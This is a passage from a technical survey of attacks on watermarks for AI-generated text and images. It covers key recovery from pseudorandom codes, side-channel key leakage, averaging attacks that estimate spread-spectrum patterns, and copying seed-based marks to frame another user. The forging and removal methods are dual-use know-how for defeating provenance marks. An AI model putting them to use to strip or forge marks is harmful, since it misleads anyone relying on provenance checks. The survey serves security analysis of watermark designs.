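Gunn and colleagues suggest seven positions for cryptographic undetectability, and an ordinary computer can do $2^{45}$ operations in hours. Christ and Gunn gave no concrete parameters for text, so the cryptanalysis set them using the rule from the image scheme. The "claimed" security for text is therefore not strictly Christ and Gunn's claim. An attack that takes $2^{100}$ operations is also beyond any real attacker, even though it falls short of the usual 128-bit standard.

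### Weak keys

The cryptanalysis found another weakness in how programs generate keys. A quick method fills a small part of $G$ with random rows and makes every other row the XOR of $t-1$ of those. In the DeepSeek test, 922 random rows produced the other 17,510. With $t = 4$, there are about 130 million ways to combine three of the 922, and the 17,510 rows form 153 million pairs, so at least two of them are likely to be identical.

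If two rows of $G$ are identical, the corresponding bits of $Gs$ are always equal. After noise flips each bit with 20% probability, they still agree 68% of the time, compared with 50% in a random string. The attacker finds identical rows by sorting $G$, which takes almost no time.

| Outputs | Positions per check | Keys with identical rows | Marked outputs detected | Unmarked outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
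| Text | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Text | 4 | 63% | 59% | 10% |
| Images | 3 | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Images | 4 | 2% | 100% | 0% |

Weak keys become rare as each check covers more positions. For text with $n = 2^{17}$, an estimated 7% or so of keys are weak with five positions per check, and about one in 800,000 with seven. The cryptanalysis's estimate of the work this attack takes includes searching through many operators' keys to find a weak one. The attack doesn't help against a particular operator whose key has no identical rows.

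The change proposed in the cryptanalysis is to generate $P$ first and compute $G$ from it by Gaussian elimination. This makes identical rows very unlikely. The computation time grows as $n^3$ instead of $n^2$, but the operator does this only once per key, and for an image key it would take minutes at most.

### If the operator keeps $G$ secret

Both key attacks start from $G$, which the operator doesn't have to publish. Gunn and colleagues use a single secret key for embedding and detection. An operator would publish $G$ to let other parties embed the watermark, but those parties could then put it on anything they like. The figure of four million operations doesn't apply if the operator keeps $G$ private.

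Christ and Gunn point out that if $t$ is a fixed small number, an attacker can still find the checks by trying every possible one and seeing which hold unusually often across many codewords. Christ, Golowich and colleagues note that this recovers the key of the most robust image watermark in about $n^3$ steps. Keeping $z$ secret doesn't help, because a check in the key then either holds or fails unusually often, and the attacker can look for both.

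A codeword of 16,384 bits has about 730 billion possible checks on three positions. At 7.4% noise, a true check holds in 81% of images, or about 162 out of 200, while a false check holds in 100 on average. About one false check would hold in at least 150 or at most 50 of the 200 images by chance. An attacker could therefore find nearly all the true checks with roughly 200 images and a few trillion simple operations. For text at 20% noise, the attacker would need about 1,500 answers. Identical rows are easier to find this way and would take about 500 answers.

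With seven positions, there are $2^{86}$ possible checks, too many to try. Meet-in-the-middle works on the rows of $G$ because they match exactly, so sorting brings the two halves of a check together. It doesn't transfer easily to noisy outputs, which match only approximately and so can't be paired by sorting. There may be a cleverer search that takes fewer than $2^{86}$ steps, but an operator who keeps $G$ secret and uses seven positions is still much more secure than the $2^{45}$ in the table suggests.

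This protection makes the watermark less robust. At 7.4% noise, 66% of seven-position checks hold, so the watermark is easy to detect. But if heavy editing raises the noise to 30%, only 50.08% of seven-position checks hold, compared with 53.2% of three-position checks. The image scheme has roughly 15,700 checks, which is too few to distinguish 50.08% from chance.

### Why the proof doesn't settle the matter

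Christ and Gunn prove that, under their assumptions, no polynomial-time attacker can distinguish codewords from random strings once $n$ is large enough. Each check can cover at most about $\log n$ positions, or noise would hide it from the detector. An attacker can therefore search for the checks in about $n^{\log n}$ steps. This running time, called quasipolynomial, eventually outgrows every polynomial, so the attack doesn't contradict the proof. But the number of steps is not very large for the values of $n$ that fit into an image.

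Security also grows slowly with codeword length. One extra key bit doubles the work of a brute-force attack on AES, but in an LDPC-PRC, raising $t$ from seven positions to fourteen while keeping it at half of $\log_2 n$ requires lengthening the codeword from 16,384 bits to 268 million. The work of a meet-in-the-middle attack then rises from $2^{45}$ to about $2^{170}$.

To bring key recovery from $G$ up to about $2^{128}$ operations, the cryptanalysis gives these combinations:

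| Positions per check | Code length in bits | Tokens at 18 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | $2^{20}$ | 58,000 |
| 13 | $2^{23}$ | 466,000 |
| 11 | $2^{26}$ | 3.7 million |
| 9 | $2^{32}$ | 239 million |

The first row would fit into a very long answer, but Christ and Gunn's detector would then tolerate a total noise rate of only about 8%. Even the unreadable text in the DeepSeek test had a noise rate of 20%. For images, the largest starting list in the cryptanalysis has $2^{16}$ numbers.

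A third attack in the cryptanalysis removed the watermark from 67–96% of test images, depending on how much change it allowed. For 128-bit security against this attack, codewords would need to be longer than $2^{24}$ bits, or over 900,000 tokens. That length reflects a limit on robustness and doesn't measure how well the key stays hidden.

### Codes without sparse checks

Later PRCs used different mathematics but kept small hidden patterns, and Christ, Golowich and colleagues report that all of them allow quasipolynomial attacks. Their own construction contains no small pattern to search for. It starts from a standard error-correcting code that everybody knows how to decode, such as a Reed–Solomon code, whose codewords list the values of a polynomial at $n$ points. The secret key is a disguise:

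1. The operator picks a random reordering of the $n$ positions.
2. For each position, the operator picks a random relabelling of the symbols that can appear there.
3. For each output, the generator draws a random codeword, applies the same reordering and relabelling, and replaces some symbols with random ones.

The detector undoes the disguise and runs the standard decoder. Secrecy depends on the new permuted codes conjecture, which says that the disguised codewords look random. This conjecture follows from an older one about "permuted puzzles", which cryptographers used for private database searches. The new conjecture may hold even against attackers whose running time grows like $2^{n^c}$ for some constant $c$, which would give far better security than the quasipolynomial limit.

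Leaving out any part of the disguise can make the code insecure. Without the relabelling, a constant number of Reed–Solomon codewords is enough to reveal the code. In a binary code, relabelling means XORing every codeword with the same secret string. If the operator didn't also reorder the positions, an attacker could XOR two codewords to cancel that string and run the standard decoder on the result.

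The evidence for the full conjecture is limited. Christ, Golowich and colleagues rule out some simple kinds of attack and invite others to look for counterexamples. They also prove that, for codes with a small alphabet, a set of codewords is almost indistinguishable from random, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, if its size is proportional to $\log n$. For $n = 16{,}384$, $\log_2 n$ is only 14, while an operator's key marks millions of outputs.

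The resulting text watermark tolerates edits even from an attacker who knows the secret key, and it works at any constant entropy per token. However, the fraction of edits it is proved to tolerate is small and shrinks roughly with the seventh power of the entropy, so halving the entropy divides it by about 128. The construction also has no public key for embedding, but this removes the starting point of the attacks on $G$.

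In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) build a code that needs only a PRF and a public counter that nobody can tamper with. With AES as the PRF, the secrecy of the key would again rest on a well-tested cipher. The code tolerates changes to almost half of the bits, and they prove that no code of this kind can survive changes to more than half. The counter may be awkward in practice, because a detector that doesn't know a text's count has to try every possible count. Christ, Gunn and Zamir avoided a counter for this reason.

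## What if part of the key itself is exposed?

The attacks so far start from marked outputs or a public key. Part of the secret key can also leak when an employee copies a file, a backup ends up on the wrong server, or someone measures the machine that runs the generator. The time a computation takes, the power it draws and the radiation it gives off can all depend on the key. Cryptographers call these sources of information side channels. *Simultaneous Hardcore Bits and Cryptography Against Memory Attacks* (Akavia, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2009) describes a "cold-boot attack" that read a large part of the stored keys from memory chips even after the power was off, and recovered keys for RSA and AES.

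A watermarking key is in constant use, which gives side channels many chances. Pietrzak (2009), in *A Leakage-Resilient Mode of Operation*, notes that such attacks often extract a little information from each computation and then combine it. A generator that computes its choice from the key at every token uses the key 24 million times to write 30,000 responses of 800 tokens. (Calculations without a named source are worked here.)

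### One leaked bit

The PRF definition applies only when the whole key is secret. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026), for example, guarantees random-looking values only for a uniformly sampled key.

Suppose the one bit that leaks is the first bit of $F_k(0)$, the function's value at input 0. The attacker asks for the value at 0 and compares its first bit with the leaked one. They always match if the function is $F_k$, and match half the time if it is truly random. The attacker's advantage is therefore one half, but Mantri and Wang's standard allows at most $2^{-128}$. This attack works against every PRF, however long its key.

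The leak may do very little damage to a watermark. In a one-token red-green scheme, the leaked bit could be the colour of one token after one context, out of 2.5 billion such colours. But security proofs for watermarks usually begin by replacing the pseudorandom function (PRF) with a random function, and the definition of a PRF no longer justifies that step after a leak.

### What a leak can't do

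A leak helps much less when the attacker must produce something hard to guess, such as a whole key or a valid authentication tag. Dodis and Yu (2012) prove in *Overcoming Weak Expectations* that the earlier limit on finding a partly leaked secret applies to every such task, so $\ell$ leaked bits multiply the chance of success by at most $2^\ell$.

Forging a watermark is also a task of this kind, but the chance of success before the leak isn't always small. A red-green detector with a threshold of $z = 4$ accepts about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. After a 10-bit leak, a forger who has seen no marked text succeeds at most about 3% of the time. After a 15-bit leak, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the forger's chance of success. In theory, the forger could write a list of 32,768 texts in advance, and the 15 leaked bits could give the position of one that the detector accepts. About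 65% of such lists contain at least one accepted text. With Mantri and Wang's soundness requirement, by contrast, even a 64-bit leak leaves a chance of at most $2^{-64}$.

Real leaks are rarely this useful to an attacker. If the attacker reads half of a 128-bit AES key, the known approach is to try the remaining $2^{64}$ possibilities on a few marked outputs, which takes about seven months at a trillion keys per second. If an operator uses a 256-bit seed and half of it leaks, 128 bits are still unknown.

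### PRFs on random inputs

The one-bit attack needs to know in advance which input it will ask about. A weak PRF is a function whose values look random when the inputs are themselves random and the attacker can't choose them. Pietrzak proved that every weak PRF tolerates some leakage. If an attacker without the leak has an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$, then after $\ell$ bits leak the advantage is at most roughly

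$$2^\ell\left(\varepsilon + \frac{q^2}{2^{n+1}}\right),$$

where $q$ is the number of values the attacker sees and $n$ is the length of the inputs in bits. The second term allows for repeated inputs.

The proof turns an attack that uses leaked bits into one that doesn't. If the first attack works on partly exposed keys, it must have a real advantage on a noticeable share of all keys. The new attacker runs it many times on fresh random inputs and counts its answers. With a truly random function, the runs are independent as long as no input repeats, so the count stays near its expected value. With a vulnerable key, the count moves away from that value. This test fails for an ordinary PRF because the attack may query the function at 0 in every run and get the same answer, so the runs are not independent.

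All these runs make the guarantee hard to use. With $\varepsilon = 2^{-80}$ and 20 leaked bits, Pietrzak's bound on an attacker's advantage is about $2^{-59}$ if inputs never repeat, but it covers only attackers with less than $2^{-60}$ of the original running time and number of queries. Dodis and Yu need only two runs. If no attacker with twice the resources has an advantage above $\delta$ when the key is fully secret, an attacker's advantage after $\ell$ bits leak is at most $\sqrt{2^{\ell-1}\delta}$. For the same numbers, this bound is less than one in a billion, and it covers attackers with half the original resources.

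### Are watermark contexts random?

In most text watermarks, the same contexts recur. "The" is the context for about one token in twenty, and an attacker who chooses prompts can make the model repeat other contexts as often as they like. Hashing the context first doesn't help, since "the" has the same hash every time.

Even uniformly random contexts would often be too short. A single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so the second term in Pietrzak's bound reaches 1 after about 360 values, even if no bits have leaked. Four tokens take about 62 bits, which makes the term about 0.00005 for 24 million contexts. A 10-bit leak raises it to about 5%, and a 20-bit leak makes the bound useless. Pietrzak also has a result for inputs that are hard to predict without being uniformly random, but it applies only to an attacker who sees one value.

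The contexts in the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir come closest to what these theorems need. Each response gets its own block, and any particular earlier block recurs with probability at most $2^{-128}$. The blocks still aren't uniformly random, because they are ordinary text.

### Models of leakage

Akavia and colleagues let the attacker choose any function of the secret key and see its output, up to a set number of bits. This model, called bounded leakage, covers a stolen half of the key, a parity, or a more complex calculation. In the weaker version, the attacker must choose the function before seeing the public key. The stronger version lets them choose several functions, one after another.

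They proved that, in the weaker version, a public-key encryption scheme by Oded Regev stays secure even if nearly all the bits of its secret key leak, provided the underlying problem is hard enough at a correspondingly smaller size. RSA, by contrast, breaks once half the bits of its stored key are known. How much leakage a system tolerates therefore depends on its design as well as its key length.

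Bounded leakage describes marked text poorly, because about 460 tokens can determine a 128-bit seed. In *On Cryptography with Auxiliary Input*, Dodis, Kalai and Lovett (2009) allow leaks that determine the whole key, as long as computing the key from them is exponentially hard. They built symmetric encryption that stays secure under this condition. In *Public-Key Encryption Schemes with Auxiliary Inputs*, Dodis, Goldwasser and colleagues (2010) did the same for public-key encryption and extended the Goldreich–Levin theorem from single bits to values in large finite fields.

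Some schemes change their keys as they run, which lets them stay secure even if leaks continue indefinitely. Pietrzak's cipher alternates between two secret keys and replaces each after use, so it stays secure even if a few bits leak every round, provided that only the key in use leaks. *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* (Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a public-key system that updates its secret key over time. A watermarking operator can't simply copy this approach, because if an update changes the marking rule, the detector has to keep the old key to recognise old texts, and a thief can still steal that key from the detector.

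### Learning with errors

Regev's scheme relies on learning with errors (LWE), a relative of LPN. The attacker again sees random equations in a secret, but the arithmetic is modulo a large number $q$ instead of 2, and every equation has a small error instead of an occasional flipped bit. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved in *Robustness of the Learning with Errors Assumption* (2010) that LWE stays hard when part of the secret leaks. If $k$ bits of uncertainty remain in a secret made of zeros and ones, the problem is about as hard as ordinary LWE with a fully random secret of $k/\log_2 q$ numbers.

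We write the equations as $As + x$, where $A$ is the random matrix of coefficients, $s$ is the secret and $x$ are the errors.

1. Replace $A$ with $BC + Z$, where $B$ is tall and narrow, $C$ is short and wide, and $Z$ contains small errors. If ordinary LWE is hard, nobody can efficiently notice the change.
2. The equations become $B(Cs) + Zs + x$. Multiplying by $C$ compresses the partly known $s$ into a shorter secret $Cs$ that is almost perfectly random.
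3. The errors in $x$ are so much larger than $Zs$ that they hide it. What remains is ordinary LWE with the secret $Cs$.

The third step requires a very large $q$, so the secret must be long. With a 40-bit $q$, a remaining problem of size 500 needs about 20,000 unknown bits, so a designer who expects half the secret to leak would start with 40,000. But the designer doesn't have to fix the amount of leakage in advance, because security declines gradually as more bits leak.

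Not every hard problem behaves this way. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that knowing a small fraction of the bits of one prime factor is enough to factor an RSA number. The proof they cite for LPN with leakage relies on a less established assumption.

A proof about the secret in learning parity with noise (LPN) wouldn't cover the key of Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom code, because that key is the set of parity checks, while each codeword uses a new LPN secret.

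### Three keys, each partly exposed

We compare a red-green watermark that uses a 128-bit PRF seed, a red-green watermark that stores a single green list as a table, and the image watermark of Gunn and colleagues with three positions per check. For the table, we assume that half the vocabulary is green, about 80% of tokens in marked text are green, and the exposed entries are as common in text as the rest.

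| Secret | Storage | After 1% leaks | After half leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRF seed | 16 bytes | $2^{127}$ keys left to try | $2^{64}$ keys left to try |
| One green list | 6 kilobytes | Detects the mark in about 4,500 tokens | Detects the mark in about 90 tokens |
| Parity checks | 80 kilobytes | Detects the mark in one image | Detects and forges the mark |

Part of a seed is useless until the attacker finds the rest, but each exposed entry in a green list is useful immediately. About 45 tokens of known colour are enough to reach $z = 4$. A forger can pass the detector with a 200-token text if about 29% of its tokens come from the exposed green ones and the rest are guesses. This is easy if half the list is exposed. If only 1% is exposed, it depends on whether the 250 or so exposed green tokens include common words.

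Parity checks are the most fragile of the three. The attack on the public key needed fewer than ten checks, and one percent of the image key is about 157. At the measured noise rate, about 127 of those hold in a marked image, compared with 79 by chance. The difference is nearly eight standard deviations. The attacker also needs the random string $z$ that the generator adds to each codeword, or enough images to learn whether each check usually holds or fails. With about 5% of the checks, an attacker could choose starting signs that satisfy all of them, which would be enough to trigger a detector with a threshold of four standard deviations.

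The number of leaked bits is therefore a poor measure of harm. A leak of 128 bits could expose the whole seed or only three parity checks. An operator can store just the seed and compute the green list or the checks from it when needed, but the expanded version then sits in the machine's memory, where a cold-boot attack could find it. The intermediate values computed from a seed can also be sensitive. In Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's tree construction of PRFs, an attacker who gets one value just below the root can compute the function on half of all inputs without learning the seed. Pietrzak warns that constructions of this kind don't generally preserve resistance to leakage.

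Using independent keys limits the damage when one is exposed. In the scheme of Cohen and colleagues, someone who steals one of the 56 keys can recognise blocks marked with it. Those blocks occur only in texts from the half of users whose number has the matching bit. The other 55 keys remain as random as before.

### Proofs for watermarks

Searches up to October 2026 found no published proof that any watermark stays undetectable after part of its key leaks. A few results come close. *ChainMark* (2026) proves that its key is hard to recover even if the key is unpredictable but not uniformly random. But its theorem assumes an attacker who can't evaluate the hash function or query the language model, and real attackers can do both. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) names a stolen key as a threat, but defines security only against someone who estimates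 the key from marked images.

The permuted-code watermark of Christ and colleagues still tolerates edits by an attacker who has the whole detection key, but that attacker can recognise marked text.

A limited guarantee of secrecy does follow from known results. For each key $K$, let $f(K)$ be a distinguisher's advantage against the model marked with that key. Suppose no test with twice the distinguisher's resources can detect the watermark with an average advantage above $d$. For a generator that stores nothing between responses, running the distinguisher twice shows that the average of $f(K)^2$ is at most $3d$, by the same reasoning that earlier limited what an attacker could learn about the seed. Dodis and Yu prove that a leak of $\ell$ bits can raise the average advantage to at most the square root of $2^\ell$ times that average, which gives

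$$\sqrt{3 \times 2^\ell \times d}.$$

| Leaked bits | Largest advantage if $d = 2^{-80}$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a trillion |
| 20 | 1.6 in a billion |
| 40 | 1.7 in a million |
| 64 | 0.7% |

The bound applies to the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, even though its pseudorandom function (PRF) no longer meets the definition of a PRF after one bit leaks. The leaked bit describes the function at one fixed input, which the generator will almost certainly never use.

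The bound holds only if the leak doesn't depend on the responses the attacker is trying to classify. A backup stolen before those responses were written meets this condition. An attacker who could choose what leaks after seeing a response could choose the detector's verdict on it, and for any watermark that works, that single bit would reveal whether the response is marked. The bound also doesn't cover power measurements taken while the generator writes a response, because they depend on both the key and the text.

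## What leaks from many watermarked images?

Some image watermarks add the same secret pattern to every picture. An attacker who averages enough of these pictures is left with the pattern, because the pictures differ and the pattern doesn't. Researchers worked out the theory of this attack about twenty years ago, and it still explains much of what can go wrong with marks for generative models. (Calculations without a named source are worked here.)

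### Averaging the pictures away

In spread-spectrum watermarking, the key is a pattern $w$ of small positive and negative numbers, one for each pixel or other feature of an image. The operator marks image $x_i$ by adding the pattern to get $y_i = x_i + w$. The detector multiplies each number in a suspected image by the corresponding number in $w$ and adds up the products. These products roughly cancel in an unmarked image, but a marked image also contributes the square of each number in $w$, which makes the total clearly positive.

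An attacker who averages $N$ marked images gets

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = w + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i.$$

If the image values vary around zero with variance $\sigma_x^2$, the last term has a variance of only $\sigma_x^2/N$. But real images share features, such as a bright sky at the top, so the attacker first subtracts the average of some unmarked images.

Suppose the pattern has 65,536 numbers and the image's variance is 1,000 times the pattern's. Genuine marked images then score about 8.1 standard deviations above unmarked ones, and the operator sets the threshold at 4. A forger averages some marked images, scales the average to the strength of the real pattern and adds it to a new image.

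| Images averaged | Strength of the remaining noise, relative to the pattern | Average score of a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 320 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 7.7 |

With 320 images, the forger passes about half the time, even though their pattern is still mostly noise. About 1,200 images raise this to 98%. A forger who adds the pattern at twice its normal strength needs only 65 images to pass half the time, but this somewhat reduces picture quality.

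### What the attacker knows

A plain average fails if the images carry different messages. Many schemes add a pattern to write a 1 and subtract it to write a 0, so the two cancel in a large collection. *Watermarking security part I* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) therefore distinguishes attackers by what they have besides marked images.

In a known-original attack, the attacker also has the unmarked versions, for example because a studio released an old film before it began to mark its DVDs. Subtracting the unmarked version from the marked one immediately reveals the mark, which the attacker can use on other films. In a known-message attack, the attacker knows which images carry a 0, reverses the sign of those images and then averages as before. In a watermarked-only attack, the attacker has to work out the messages and the pattern together.

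Cayre and colleagues define a scheme's security level as the number of observations an attacker needs to estimate the key. If the key is a string of bits, they can use Shannon's unicity distance. That doesn't work for a pattern of continuous numbers, because the measure of remaining uncertainty can fall below zero and so has no natural end point. They use Fisher information instead, which measures how sharply the probability of the observed images changes when the pattern changes slightly. For $N$ independent images with bell-shaped noise, it equals

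$$\frac{N}{\sigma_x^2}$$

for each number in the pattern. (Their formula has an extra factor of 1/4, apparently from a slip in a derivative.) By the Cramér–Rao bound, no estimator that is right on average can have a variance below the inverse of this, $\sigma_x^2/N$. Averaging reaches the bound, so under these assumptions a cleverer unbiased method wouldn't reduce the number of images in the table.

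Real images give the attacker extra information because neighbouring pixels have similar values. Shterev and Dunson (2012), in *Bayesian Watermark Attacks*, used this in a watermarked-only attack. In one test they added a secret pattern to about half of 4,096 blocks of 64 values, chosen at random, with the same 1,000-to-1 ratio of variances as above. Even if the attacker knew which blocks were marked, comparing the average marked and unmarked blocks would leave an error about as large as the pattern. Their program also had to identify the marked blocks, yet they report a very accurate estimate of the pattern. The program took about six minutes, and a faster version took less than one. It also learns how the values in a block vary together, which probably explains why it does better than averaging.

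One defence is to choose the marked values so that, over many messages, they have the same distribution along the secret pattern as unmarked ones. *Natural Watermarking* uses this defence and claims that nobody can estimate the secret patterns from marked images alone. But images that carry the same bit still fall on the same side of the pattern, so an attacker who knows the messages can average those images to estimate it.

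### When a nearly right key is enough

The forger in the example never finds the exact pattern. Any pattern whose correlation with the real one is at least 0.49 gets half of the forgeries past the detector. Bas and Furon (2013), in *A New Measure of Watermarking Security*, propose measuring security by an effective key length that takes such near misses into account. If $p$ is the probability that the attacker picks a key equivalent to the real one, the effective length is

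$$-\log_2 p \ \text{ bits.}$$

The pattern in the example takes up 524,288 bits when stored at 8 bits per number. A random pattern is close enough to work in its place with a probability of about $2^{-13{,}000}$, so the effective length is about 13,000 bits. If the operator computes the pattern from a 128-bit seed, the attacker can guess the seed instead, so the effective length is at most 128 bits. Once the attacker has a few hundred marked images, the effective length falls to almost nothing because averaging the images produces an equivalent key, although the seed is still as hard to compute as before.

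*Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* gives an effective key length of 128 bits for the system in BOWS-2, an international watermark-breaking contest. Papers using this measure disagree on whether robustness reduces security. *Practical Key Length of Watermarking Systems* finds a trade-off, as one would expect, since a detector that accepts heavily damaged images may also accept a wider range of wrong keys. The BOWS-2 paper concludes that robustness and security don't have to conflict, because security also depends on where the marked images lie within the region the detector accepts.

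### Marks in the starting noise

The pseudorandom-code (PRC) watermark for images takes the signs of a diffusion model's random starting numbers from a codeword. It belongs to a family called seed-based watermarks, which change how the operator draws those numbers. ("Seed" in this name means the starting numbers, not the stored bits of the key.) Gaussian Shading, a well-known member of the family, takes the signs from an encrypted message:

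1. The generator repeats the bits of a message until it has one bit for each starting number. A 256-bit message fills 16,384 numbers if each bit appears 64 times.
2. It encrypts the resulting string with the secret key, so that the bits look random.
3. It draws the starting numbers and uses the encrypted bits as their signs.

The detector recovers the signs with the same backward step used for the PRC watermark, decrypts them, and takes a majority vote over the copies of each message bit.

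The starting numbers have their ordinary distribution when averaged over keys. The encryption also needs a nonce to keep this true across many images. A nonce is a number that the operator uses only once, so that each encrypted string is different. Shehata, Kolluri and Saxena (2024), in *CLUE-MARK*, point out that Gaussian Shading's proof of undetectability assumes a new nonce for every image, which is hard to arrange in practice because the detector would have to know which nonce belongs to an image that arrives without one.

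If the operator reuses the nonce, two images are enough to expose the mark. Two images with the same message have the same signs throughout. If the detector's backward step gets 7% of each image's signs wrong, the two sets still agree in 87% of places, compared with 50% for unmarked images. If the messages differ, comparing the signs cancels the encryption and leaves the difference between the two messages, with every bit repeated 64 times.

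### Copying a mark from one image

Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, define security by the number of marked images an attacker needs, much as Cayre and colleagues did. If there are $L$ starting numbers, a scheme is $\eta$-secure against a particular method of estimating the key when that method needs at least

$$N = \eta L$$

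marked images to do better than guessing. If no number of images is enough, they call the scheme perfectly secure against that method.

They give Gaussian Shading and the PRC watermark the lowest possible score, $\eta = 1/L$, which means an attacker needs only one image. In their scenario, an attacker called Eve wants to frame another user, Camille. Eve takes one of Camille's pictures, estimates its starting numbers and notes their signs. She then draws new numbers with the same signs and generates a different picture from them. The detector finds Camille's message in it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because Eve can copy the encrypted string without reading it.

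The attack should work. In the image tests of the PRC scheme, about 81% of three-position parity checks held in a marked picture. Copying adds the errors of the backward step a second time, which lowers this to about 71%, still far above the 50% for an unmarked picture. But Eve learns nothing about the key and can't mark a picture unless she already has one of Camille's. She also doesn't break undetectability, because she starts with a picture she knows is marked.

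Cayre and colleagues deliberately left copying out of their theory because they considered it a fault in how people use a watermark. They noted that a mark meant to authenticate an image should depend on that image, as a digital signature does. An operator can also catch some copies of a PRC mark, but only if they have the source image. A copy agrees with its source in most of its signs, while two genuine images have different codewords and agree in about half.

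### Hiding the directions

Gesny and Giboulot's own scheme, SSB, applies a secret rotation to the starting numbers so that Eve can't read the codeword from their signs. She can look for the rotation with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions in which data vary unusually much or little. Ordinary starting numbers have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the codeword only determines signs, the variance along the secret directions drops to $1 - 2/\pi \approx 0.36$. For a model with 8,192 starting numbers and a codeword half that long, Eve needs about 17,000 images to detect the difference, according to their formula. With another setting, the variance is 1 in every direction, and they call the scheme perfectly secure against PCA.

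That result doesn't cover simpler attacks. Even in the "perfect" setting, the values along each secret direction average about 0.46 or −0.46, depending on the user's codeword. All of Camille's pictures carry the same codeword, so Eve can average their starting numbers. If the codeword is as long as the list of starting numbers, the average over 36 pictures has a correlation of about 0.94 with the underlying pattern. Eve may then be able to forge Camille's mark without knowing the rotation.

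Eve may need fewer than 36 pictures. Gesny and Giboulot exclude direct reuse of Camille's starting numbers because the operator blocks repeats. But Eve needs a copy of the model to estimate those numbers, so she can run it on her own computer and avoid the block. In Gesny and Giboulot's measurements on Sana, an open image model, each estimate adds noise with a variance of 0.21. Copying the mark takes two estimates, one by Eve and one by the detector, for a total of 0.42. JPEG compression at quality 50 adds the same amount of noise, so a mark that survives it should also survive copying.

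### A guarantee for about one image

CLUE-Mark, by Shehata and colleagues, aims to be undetectable and bases this on a problem related to learning with errors. The generator divides 16,384 starting numbers into 512 blocks of 32 and treats each block as a point in 32-dimensional space. The key is a secret direction in that space. The points form clusters $1/\gamma$ apart along this direction but look like ordinary random noise in any perpendicular direction. Someone with the key measures each point's position along the secret direction and checks whether the positions cluster. In a simulation with 256 noisy points, the probability of seeing such strong clustering by chance was $5 \times 10^{-69}$.

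Shehata and colleagues prove that telling marked images from unmarked ones is at least as hard as telling the clustered points from ordinary noise. The original hardness proof for that problem requires $\gamma$ to be at least $2\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions, or about 11 in the 32 dimensions used here. At that value, the clusters would be so close together that they would blur when the detector estimates the starting numbers. A later proof allows much smaller values under a stronger assumption. Both proofs describe only what happens as $n$ grows, so they don't establish which value is safe in 32 dimensions. Shehata and colleagues chose $\gamma = 2$ from simulated attacks and recommend it only if the attacker has at most 1,000 points. Each image contains 512 points and the operator uses the same key for every image, so two images are enough to exceed that limit.

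Their simulations suggest that the mark resists attack somewhat longer than that. The attack looks for a direction with unusual variance, as PCA does, and succeeded with several thousand points at $\gamma = 1$. Each doubling of $\gamma$ raised the number of points needed about tenfold. The leak probably comes from a shortcut in the generator, which rounds ordinary random numbers to the nearest cluster. This rounding increases the variance along the secret direction by $1/(12\gamma^2)$, or 2% at $\gamma = 2$. In 32 dimensions, PCA can start to detect a 2% difference at about 74,000 points, or 144 images. Drawing the numbers from the exact distribution in the proof would nearly eliminate this difference in variance.

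### Marks written by neural networks

Other systems add the mark to a finished picture, using one neural network trained to write a message into the image and another trained to read it. Gesny and Giboulot point out in a follow-up from September 2026, *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, that three leading systems of this kind, VideoSeal, PixelSeal and TrustMark, have no secret key, so anyone with the software can write any message.

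Keeping part of the reading network secret wouldn't help much. Its last layer turns $L$ measurements of the image into message bits through a set of linear equations. An attacker can mount a known-message attack by marking $L+1$ images with messages of their own choice, taking the measurements and solving for the unknown coefficients.

The follow-up adds a secret rotation to such a system and claims perfect security against PCA, as for SSB. It seems to have the same weakness to copying. An attacker who knows everything except the key can measure one of Camille's pictures and give the measurements to the writing network in place of a properly encoded message, which would produce a noisier copy of her mark. Gesny and Giboulot treat copying through manipulated images as a separate problem and leave it out of their definition of security.

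*SPREADMARK* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines neural networks with the old spread-spectrum method. It uses the same 30 secret patterns for every image, one for each bit of the message, and spreads each pattern over the whole picture to make the mark harder to remove. The paper's theorem on removal assumes that the attacker's changes are unrelated to the patterns, which no longer holds once someone has estimated them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the patterns stay secret and didn't test this. They add that dense patterns may be easier to estimate, since every picture exposes more of them, and leave open how many pictures an attacker would need.

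The averaging formula gives a rough estimate of how many pictures an attacker needs. Pixel values in ordinary pictures have a standard deviation of around 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the 30 patterns together start training with a strength of 0.06. If the trained system stays near that strength and all the pictures carry the same message, averaging about 70 pictures reduces the noise to the strength of the combined pattern, which would be one user's mark. Each separate pattern is weaker, so estimating it equally well takes about 2,000 pictures with known messages. An attacker with all 30 patterns could write any message.

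### The SynthID dispute

In April 2026, The Verge reported a claim that someone had reverse-engineered SynthID, Google's image watermark, from plain black and white images, but Google denied it.

If the watermark were a fixed pattern, a few plain images would reveal it, because they contain almost no picture to average away. Black pixels can't become darker and white pixels can't become brighter, so a black image would show where the pattern adds light and a white image would show where it removes light.

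SynthID may not use a fixed pattern, however. Google DeepMind described the image version in a 2025 paper, *SynthID-Image*, and Gesny and Giboulot's follow-up classifies it as a system in which one network adds the watermark and another reads it. In such systems, the watermark's pattern can depend on the image as well as the message. A pattern that recurs in blank images may therefore be the network's response to blank images, and it may look different in a photograph.

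Finding a recurring pattern would still be a leak, since it could help someone recognise or damage the mark. But it wouldn't reveal a secret key or how the reading network works. A forger would have to add the recovered pattern to ordinary pictures and get Google's own detector to accept them.

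## What does access to the detector or a public key add?

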